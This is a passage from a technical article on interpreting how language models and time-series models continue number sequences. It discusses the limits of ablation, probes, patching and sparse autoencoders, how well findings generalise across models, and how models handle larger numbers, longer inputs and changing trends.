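Removing the larger circuit that contains these two also raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by 4.53, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 90. The researchers suggest that the circuit tracks repetition, which periodic series and repetitive text share. Such a large increase suggests that the model needs these early components for text in general, much as GPT-2 Small needs its first MLP, and not only for detecting repetition.

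## When does evidence of a mechanism show that predictions depend on it?

If removing a component worsens both a model's time-series forecasts and its ordinary text, the component may do nothing specific to forecasting. Similar doubts apply to every kind of evidence about mechanisms. The table ranks claims about a number list from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Usual evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
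|---|---|---|
| The hidden state contains the step | A probe recovers it | The probe may do the subtraction itself |
| The model needs this component | Ablating it lowers accuracy | The damage may be general, or a backup may hide the component's role |
| These components are enough | Overwriting everything else leaves the answer intact | The score depends on what replaces the rest |
| The components add the step to the last number | Editing the step changes the answer by the right amount | Another computation may predict the same change |
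| Other models do the same | Similar components turn up in them | Components that look alike may do different jobs |

### Readable but unused, needed but hidden

Suppose a model's hidden state has only two entries, the last number and the one before it. After 12, 15, 18, the entries are 18 and 15. The model answers 21 because it has memorised that 21 follows 18. A linear probe can recover the step exactly by subtracting 15 from 18, and the same subtraction works on any other list. But the model ignores the second entry, so if a researcher changes the 15 to 16, the probe's reading drops from 3 to 2 and the model still answers 21.

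Ablation can also miss a component that a prediction depends on. A second imaginary model adds the outputs of two components, A and B, to the last number. A outputs the step, and B outputs the step only when A outputs zero. Setting A's output to zero therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, even though the intact model gets the step from A.

| | A's output | B's output | Answer after 12, 15, 18 |
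|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| A removed | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| B removed | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Of components A and B, only A normally contributes to the answer, but a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Patching can identify A. The model answers 18 when given the list 18, 18, 18. Inserting A's output from the original run into this run raises the answer to 21, while inserting B's output, which was zero, changes nothing.

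Restoring activity isn't always the better method, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when components work in series and each depends on the others, corrupting a clean run reveals all of them, while restoring a corrupted run reveals only the last. Patching in both directions guards against both problems.

Real models seem to have backup components, which may be why removing head 9.1 from GPT-2 Small did little harm to its performance on numerals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the answer at the same time.

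### What replaces the missing component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects how important the component looks. Suppose a component outputs a list's step (the difference between consecutive numbers) plus 5, and later layers subtract the 5 and add the step to the last number. The test lists have steps from 1 to 9, all equally common, so the component's average output is 10.

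| Replacement | Output | Answer after 12, 15, 18 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Average over the test lists | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| Output from a list with a step of 2 | 7 | 20 | 1 |

Zeroing does the most damage because it also removes the constant 5, which is unrelated to this list. On a list with a step of 5, the component's normal output would equal the average, so replacing it with the average would have no effect.

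Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for published circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Their main example was the GPT-2 circuit for identifying who receives an object. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should favour Mary over John. The original study replaced activations outside the circuit with averages and found that the model kept 87% of its preference for Mary. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

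Overwriting individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, and using activity from another prompt instead of an average lowered it. The score also depended on whether the leads were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. The circuit's average lead is 98% of the full model's. Dividing prompt by prompt instead gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%.

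Miller and colleagues also found that the correct circuit can be disputed even in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input preserves that information, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the activity to zero destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

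The percentages for different number circuits are not comparable because Lan and colleagues replaced activity with averages, while Hanna and colleagues replaced it with activity from other prompts. Llama 2 failed almost completely when its counting heads were zeroed, but part of the damage may come from losing the heads' constant outputs. Bao also used zeroing and found that time-series models can do without many middle components, a result that is more convincing because zeroing is a harsh test.

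In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models. The circuits of attention heads and MLPs shared most of their components even when the tasks were unrelated, so removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. This is another reason to doubt that random heads are an adequate control for Llama 2's counting circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied more within each task.

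Circuits also change with the wording or form of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of connections in circuits for variants of the same task. The average overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was between 0.30 and 0.66. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 46 connections at an overlap of 0.30 and about 80 at 0.66.

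### Features from a network that has learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder should find much less of interest in an untrained network than in a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They copied each model, replaced the copy's trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the hidden states of both versions. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature and used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new examples were the ones that activated the feature.

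In many settings the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest Pythia model than in larger ones. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

That control suggests that the result arises because random weights still give each token a consistent starting vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one word. In the randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "small" and another to "tasks". These features are easy to explain, but the network didn't need to learn anything to produce them. In a number list, a feature active only on the token "7" would be equally weak evidence, while one active whenever the step between numbers is 7, whatever the numbers are, would be much stronger.

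Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They note that earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess had found clearer differences between trained and random networks, and they do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

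In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to trained language models. They kept the language model intact but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in hidden states explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
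| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because it suggests that even a successful edit doesn't show that the autoencoder found the model's own features. But at least one of the partly random versions is a generous baseline, because it let each feature's direction move during training as long as the cosine with its random start stayed at 0.8 or above, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length could be learned.

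They also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Like Mishra's autoencoders for Chronos, the fourth type limits how many features can be active at once, and it recovered 43%. A list of labelled features may therefore leave out most of what a model represents, especially rarer patterns. Yıldırım cites the result on random networks as a reason to judge features in forecasting models by their effect on the forecast.

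### When several explanations fit

Finding one circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour doesn't rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in different ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

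Méloux and colleagues found that several different parts of the network reproduced its answers without error, and that the neurons in each part had more than one consistent interpretation. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly, each in several parts of the network.

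XOR has only four possible inputs, so it offers fewer chances to tell incompatible explanations apart than number lists do. For example, patching distinguished between the two ways Llama 3.1 could have continued the lists with repeated steps. But larger models also contain more places where an explanation could fit by accident, so the small XOR experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in Llama.

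One response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. This seems reasonable for forecasting, provided that the explanation also predicts behaviour in unusual cases. A circuit can match the full model on average and still fail on those cases. For example, it could match on 95 of 100 lists and fail on all five that cross from 999 to 1000. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit that identifies who receives an object matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a circuit which preserves performance on a whole set of prompts also preserves it on any subset, within the same tolerance, but this isn't true when performance is measured by an average such as accuracy.

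### From one model to another

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect head 9.1 of another model to act like head 9.1 of GPT-2 Small. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five things that two models might share. Their components might serve the same function, appear at the same point in training, be at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

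Trott tested two of these, timing and depth, on heads that attend to the previous token. He compared four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each that differed only in their random starting point. Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in nearly all the runs. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' depth varied considerably more than their timing.

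All these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so this is an easy test of generalisation. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. This matters for number sequences because Xu's search for successor heads by attention pattern picked out a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. To show that a counting mechanism generalises, a researcher would have to find heads with the same function in the second model and repeat the interventions there.

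### Asking the model how it made the forecast

Claude's account of carrying the 1 suggests caution about treating a model's explanation of its own forecast as evidence, though an explanation may be easier to get than any of these experimental results. Sarfati and colleagues tested such explanations on a larger scale, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model that answers questions about world events from news articles. Their results don't cover numerical series, and some of the researchers work for Eternis, which makes the model.

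They removed one article at a time and compared the model's stated confidence and written reasoning before and after. Confidence changed by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt, so a reader could not have told from the reasoning that the missing article mattered.

The 23% may be too high, because each confidence figure averages only three runs. If single runs varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, then more than half the time two such averages would differ by over 5 points even with no article removed. In those cases there would be no influence to find in the reasoning.

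When given a false article, the model accepted its evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions. It accepted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The written reasoning therefore reflected added evidence more reliably than removed evidence.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate from hidden states whether an answer was correct. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence in 83.6% of cases across both experiments, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. The probe can therefore detect a change that the text leaves out, but the result is correlational and doesn't identify the computation behind the change.

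When a larger version of the forecaster answered without reasoning, it gave the same answer as its most common one with reasoning on 67% of test questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Numerical forecasting may be different, since more reasoning effort helped Gemini considerably on WhatIf-Bench. Researchers could test whether a forecast depends on the written reasoning by changing a number in that reasoning and checking whether the forecast changes to match.

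### Tests for a claim about a numerical mechanism

Suppose researchers claim that a model holds the step of a list at the last number and adds it to that number. The claim should pass five tests:

1. It should hold on new lists, including ones the model gets wrong. The patching study of Llama 3.1 traced only lists that Llama got right. If a model holds a step of 5 where the true step is 3, its answer should be 2 too high.
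2. The model should beat the last-value baseline on the same lists. A probe of its hidden states should also recover the step better than the same kind of probe trained on the token embeddings alone.
3. Removing the proposed components should do more damage than removing equally many random ones, and more than removing components that matter for an unrelated task. Any features involved should be absent from a copy of the model with random weights.
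4. The researchers should predict the new answer before they intervene. If they raise the stored step by 4, the answer should rise by exactly 4. Changing a quantity that the claim treats as irrelevant should leave the answer as it was.
5. The same interventions should work in at least one other model, preferably one with a different tokeniser. If they fail there, the claim may still be true of the first model, but it isn't a general account of how language models continue lists.

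## Do the learned methods hold outside the range in which they were tested?

A mechanism that passes every test on numbers up to 999 can still fail at 1002. Researchers found most of the known circuits for counting and adding by testing models on small whole numbers, short lists and simple steps. Real data soon goes beyond these. It may contain larger numbers, longer lists or unfamiliar rules, or the process that produces it may change.

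### A list that crosses 1000

The list 990, 993, 996, 999 should continue with 1002. Llama 3.1 encodes 999 as one token but 1002 as two, "100" and "2". The studies of its arithmetic didn't test lists like this, so the predictions here are inferences from their results.

The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180 stays inactive for 999 + 3. Activating it wouldn't help, because it can only make the tokens "150" to "180" more likely. To produce 1002, the model would need other neurons that respond to results from 1000 to 1009 and make the token "100" more likely.

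A rule about last digits could also work for larger numbers. Adding a number that ends in 9 to one that ends in 3 gives a sum that ends in 2, whether that sum is 12, 302 or 1002, so a model that learned this on small numbers doesn't need a new rule for the last digit. But once the answer passes 1000, the model needs the rule at a different step. The rule should favour tokens ending in 2 at the first step for 302, and at the second step for 1002, whose first token ends in 0. If it still acts at the first step for 1002, it favours wrong tokens such as "992" or "102".

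The helix account predicts a different mistake. On circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 1002 has the same position as 2, 102, 202 and so on. If the model could answer with only one token, the closest of these would be 902. An answer of 992 would suggest that the model got the last digit and rough size right, while 902 would suggest that it had also used the period-100 circle to get the last two digits. An answer of 100 would suggest that it started 1002 correctly but stopped too soon.

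Llama may well get the list right, since text is full of years and page numbers above 1000. That wouldn't show that its method of addition extends past 999. If it gets the list wrong, two similar lists would help to locate the problem:

| List | Tokens of the last number | Tokens of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 890, 893, 896, 899 | 899 | 902 |
| 990, 993, 996, 999 | 999 | 100 · 2 |
| 1090, 1093, 1096, 1099 | 109 · 9 | 110 · 2 |

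All three lists have the same step and the same last digits, and each requires a carry. A model that fails only on the middle list has trouble with the change in the number of tokens. If it also fails on the bottom list, it probably has trouble with two-token numbers in general.

Writing every number with four digits would remove the boundary. Llama 3.1 would split 0999 into "099" and "9", and 1002 into "100" and "2", so the first token would go up by one, as it does from 1099 to 1102. But leading zeros are unusual in lists and could cause other errors.

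*Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed number of digits. Each digit gets its own token, and vectors computed from wavelets, which are short waves of different widths, replace the learned embeddings of the ten digits. After fine-tuning, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the best earlier method on 7 of 10 error measures across five forecasting datasets. Because every series is rescaled first, these results don't show how the model would handle values beyond its training range.

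### Accuracy by size of number

*IntSeqBERT*, the study of a specialised model for OEIS sequences, reports how often the model predicted a sequence's last term exactly, grouped by that term's absolute value. It compares the model with one that received the size and sign of each number but not its remainders, and with a plain transformer that had a token for each number.

| Size of the term | Full model | Without remainders | Plain transformer |
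|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 68.34% | 54.55% | 14.11% |
| 100 to $10^5$ | 20.82% | 5.61% | 0% |
| $10^5$ to $10^{20}$ | 0.31% | 0.03% | 0% |
| $10^{20}$ to $10^{50}$ | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |

The plain transformer has tokens only for 0 to 19,999, so it can't produce a larger number. But it also scored zero between 100 and 100,000, where many numbers do have tokens, so the missing tokens can't fully explain the failure.

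Remainders nearly quadrupled accuracy between 100 and 100,000. This fits the idea that a last-digit rule keeps working on larger numbers than a rough estimate of size does, because the estimate's errors grow with the number. A 1% error is 1 at 100 but ten billion at $10^{12}$.

For very large numbers, the model needs many remainders at once. The remainders after division by 97, 99, 100 and 101 together narrow the answer to one number in about 97 million. On average, the model gets about half of its remainders right. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting each of these four right, it would get all four right about 6% of the time.

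The table overstates the effect of size alone, because the largest terms in OEIS tend to come from fast-growing sequences such as factorials, whose rules may also be harder. About 16% of the terms the model trained on were between $10^5$ and $10^{20}$, so its failures on numbers of that size don't come from leaving its training range.

A model with a separate token for each value also needs more data as the range grows. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained small transformers on sine waves, with the values sorted into $V$ bins. They then measured how well a linear probe could recover each bin's position from its embedding. With $D$ as the amount of training data, the unexplained variation followed

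$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

A model with twice as many bins therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn their order equally well. The formula comes from models with at most 1,024 bins, but Chronos, which has 4,096, has the same problem. If its training series rarely reach a bin, they provide little evidence of which bins are next to it.

### Longer inputs

A model may know how to continue a list and still lose track of the numbers in it. Suppose an attention head gives the right position a score 5 higher than each of $n$ others. The softmax gives that position a weight of

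$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

If the right position scores 5 higher than each of the others, it gets 82.7% of the attention head's weight when there are 31 others. With 511 others, it gets 22.5%, so most of what the head retrieves comes from the wrong positions. If it scored 10 higher, it would still get about 98%. Longer inputs should therefore do the most harm when many positions score nearly as high as the right one, as they may in a long list of similar numbers.

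Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SepSeq*, call this effect attention dispersion and tried to reduce it by changing the layout of the input. They tested nine language models, including several versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek, on lists of 2 to 512 numbers. The synthetic tasks included finding the position of the largest number and counting the ones in a list of zeros and ones. Average accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew, but stayed almost level when the researchers replaced the ordinary separator with a line break at regular intervals.

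Across these tasks and four sets of more realistic questions, line breaks improved accuracy by a relative 35.6%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 68%, and the models used 16.4% fewer tokens. Since neither the weights nor the numbers had changed, many of the original errors can't have come from a missing skill. Most of the questions were about numbers already in the list, but a model also has to find those numbers to continue a series.

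The proposed explanation is less convincing than the result. Sun and colleagues argue that a line break attracts attention, leaving less for numbers in earlier rows. But in a softmax, raising one token's score lowers every other weight by the same factor. Suppose a number in the current row has a weight of 0.3 and one in the previous row has 0.1. If the line break takes half the attention, the weights become 0.15 and 0.05, and the ratio is still three to one. To favour the current row, line breaks must also change the queries or keys. They might also help in a simpler way, because rows of equal length make it easier to count numbers and work out positions.

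Models also had trouble copying long lists, and copied those of more than 256 decimals perfectly only 14% of the time. Even a model that copied each number correctly 99.2% of the time, with independent errors, would copy 256 of them perfectly only about 13% of the time. Long outputs cause a similar problem in forecasting, where language models often lose count of how many values they have written.

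### Unfamiliar rules

A partial rule can look exact until someone tests it far enough. The numbers $2^2-1$, $2^3-1$, $2^5-1$ and $2^7-1$ are all prime, which suggests that $2^p-1$ is prime whenever $p$ is, but the next case, $2^{11}-1$, is 2,047, or 23 × 89. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) includes $2^{29}-1$ among its questions for a similar reason, since it looks like a famous prime but equals 233 × 1,103 × 2,089.

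Their test had 100 problems, with 25 each on basic arithmetic, advanced operations, checking whether numbers of up to 54 digits are prime, and the Game of 24. In that game, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 6 can make 24 as (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. The game resembles continuing a list with an unfamiliar rule, because both may require trying several possibilities before one fits.

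All five models in the main study got at least 86% of the basic arithmetic right, but Rahman and Mishra had already excluded three others for scoring below 80% on such problems. They report that the models did reasonably well on the first three sets and consistently failed at the Game of 24. The claim of consistent failure is too strong for OpenAI's o1, which averaged 90% over the four sets and so must have solved at least about 60% of the games, even if it scored perfectly on the other three sets.

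o1-mini averaged 76% overall, and the three models without built-in reasoning averaged between 58% and 63%. A follow-up in June 2025 found that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also had difficulty with the search when they couldn't use code. All these models are now old, so their scores don't show the limits of current models.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

An accurate forecaster may not have learned anything that helps with a related question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, far better than repeating the last position. They then tested whether it could easily learn Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance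 between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it on force strengths from thousands of systems, then used a program to search for formulas that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

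One of the five formulas is $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But that formula always gives a value between about 0.54 and 1, so it may just be the search program's best description of poor predictions. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model didn't learn Newton's law from training on orbits than that it learned five other laws.

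Another possible objection is that no model could infer a planet's mass from positions alone, because the mass barely affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the larger experiment by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. For our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor.

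They also found a likely reason in the board game Othello. When they trained models that predict legal moves to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. A model trained to predict the next token may keep only the information it needs for that prediction.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure on orbits partly to how the model received positions. It sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. They trained new transformers on raw coordinates, adding noise to make the models robust to their own errors, and varied how many past positions each model could use.

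| Positions available | Shape of the ellipse: probe's R² | Force: probe's R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The model given 100 past positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, while the model given two seems to compute the force at the current point. The model with the longer history made more accurate forecasts, so choosing by accuracy would favour the model that represents the force less well.

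Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to do better outside its training data, but they present this as speculation and don't test it. The probes also can't show which method each model uses. The force on a planet is nearly proportional to $x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}$, computed separately for each coordinate. A linear probe could form that sum from the current, previous and predicted positions, even if the model never used the force. A better test would be to deflect the planet partway through its orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions should predict badly until the positions from before the deflection have dropped out, while a model that uses only the last two should recover almost at once.

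### A process that changes

When a series moves to a new level, a model that copies earlier values has nothing suitable to copy. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, an October study of time-series foundation models, tested milder changes to real series. They identified eight structural features, such as a trend or switching between levels, and strengthened one at a time. To strengthen a trend, for example, they multiplied its slope by between 1.25 and 3 while keeping the last known value fixed. They then compared the change in the forecast, $\Delta\hat{y}$, with the correct change, $\Delta y$:

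$$\text{response error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (\Delta\hat{y} - \Delta y)^2}{\sum (\Delta y)^2}}$$

A perfect response scores 0, a response half the correct size scores 0.5, and no response scores 1. The table shows results for horizons of 30 to 60 steps, along with the MASE on the altered series, and lower is better throughout. "Fitted line" extends a straight line fitted to the history.

| Forecaster | Trend: response error | Trend: MASE | Levels: response error | Levels: MASE |
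|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 1.179 | 2.050 | 0.387 | 1.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.371 | 2.216 | 0.401 | 1.859 |
| Toto 2.0 | 1.611 | 2.065 | 0.397 | 1.848 |
| Moirai 2 | 2.109 | 2.260 | 0.419 | 1.998 |
| Last value | 1.000 | 4.370 | 0.560 | 2.595 |
| Fitted line | 0.000 | 8.074 | 0.711 | 7.105 |

When the trend was made steeper, all four specialised models had larger response errors than a forecast that didn't change at all, but their forecasts were far more accurate than those of either simple method. The fitted line responded perfectly but had the largest forecast error. Across six models and four sets of series, 21 of the 24 response errors for trends were above 1, and the other three were all from Chronos-2.

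Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models damp trends because they pull forecasts towards the average. A pull towards the historical average could produce an error above 1, which damping alone can't, since a forecast that moves part of the way in the right direction scores less than 1. Making a rising trend steeper while keeping the last value fixed lowers the earlier values and their average, so the forecast moves down when it should move up.

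Some of the high scores may also come from cases where the correct change is very small, because a slight unrelated movement in the forecast can then produce a large error. Zhang and colleagues accept an altered series if the correct change is at least 0.05 on a standardised scale, and they average the scores of individual pairs. The earlier test by Yang and colleagues ignored unrelated movements, which may be one reason TimesFM 3 responded almost perfectly to slopes in that test.

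The models responded much better when the gap between two levels widened. But widening the gap only exaggerates levels already in the series. It adds no new level and no switch after the forecast begins, so good scores don't show that the models can handle a process whose behavior changes.

### Why a limited method may be good enough

Many uses stay within the range where a model works well. For sums below 1000, a bag of heuristics that covers every case is as useful as a general algorithm. Users can also often rescale a series to fit the range the model handles well. An error of one unit makes the continuation of 990, 993, 996 wrong, but it matters very little in a forecast of electricity demand.

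Written reasoning can also turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps. A model that adds two 20-digit numbers digit by digit only has to add two digits and a carry at a time. Rahman and Mishra point out that errors accumulate over more steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, a hundred steps will all be right about 37% of the time. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, they will all be right about 90% of the time. A model that checks its work could do better.

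Further training can improve responses to change as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on altered series for both accuracy and response, its response error on new series fell by 20.4% and its MASE by 3.8%. Training for response alone reduced response error by a similar amount but raised MASE by 11.8%.

Code avoids many of the problems with size and search. A short program can add 3 to 999 as easily as to 9. The Game of 24 has at most 7,680 arrangements of four numbers, three operations and brackets, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Sun and colleagues object that a model that can't copy a long list can't pass it to a program correctly. This applies when the model types the numbers into the code, but not when the program reads them from the original file.

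### Checks before relying on a forecast

Most users can't inspect a model's hidden states, but they can change its input and see whether the forecast changes as it should.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back the latest values, forecast them and compare with simple baselines | A model no better than repeating the last value or season | A change after the history ends |
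| Add 1,000 to every value and forecast again | Dependence on particular tokens or sizes | A rule that is equally wrong at every size |
| Add line breaks to a long list | Numbers lost in the input | A misreading that stays the same in both layouts |
| Make the trend steeper in a copy of the data | A forecast that ignores or reverses the trend | A poor forecast that responds correctly |
| Shuffle the values and ask for the pattern | A tendency to find rules in noise | A real pattern that is about to end |
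| Have the model write code and run it on the original file | Slips in arithmetic or copying | The wrong rule, carried out exactly |

The first check can make a model look better than it is if the model's training data included the held-back values, so recent or private data is better. The trend check needs particular care because a fitted line passes it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues used response errors to pick three promising models for unseen series with a strong trend. Their picks included the most accurate model in 22 of 39 cases, compared with 25 when they picked by ordinary accuracy. Across all eight features, response errors did slightly better, with 145 of 211 cases compared with 138.

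None of these checks can detect a change that hasn't happened yet. If a rival shop opens next month, a model may pass every check on last year's sales and still forecast too high. Comparing each week's error with the seasonal baseline's would reveal the problem, but only after some bad forecasts.
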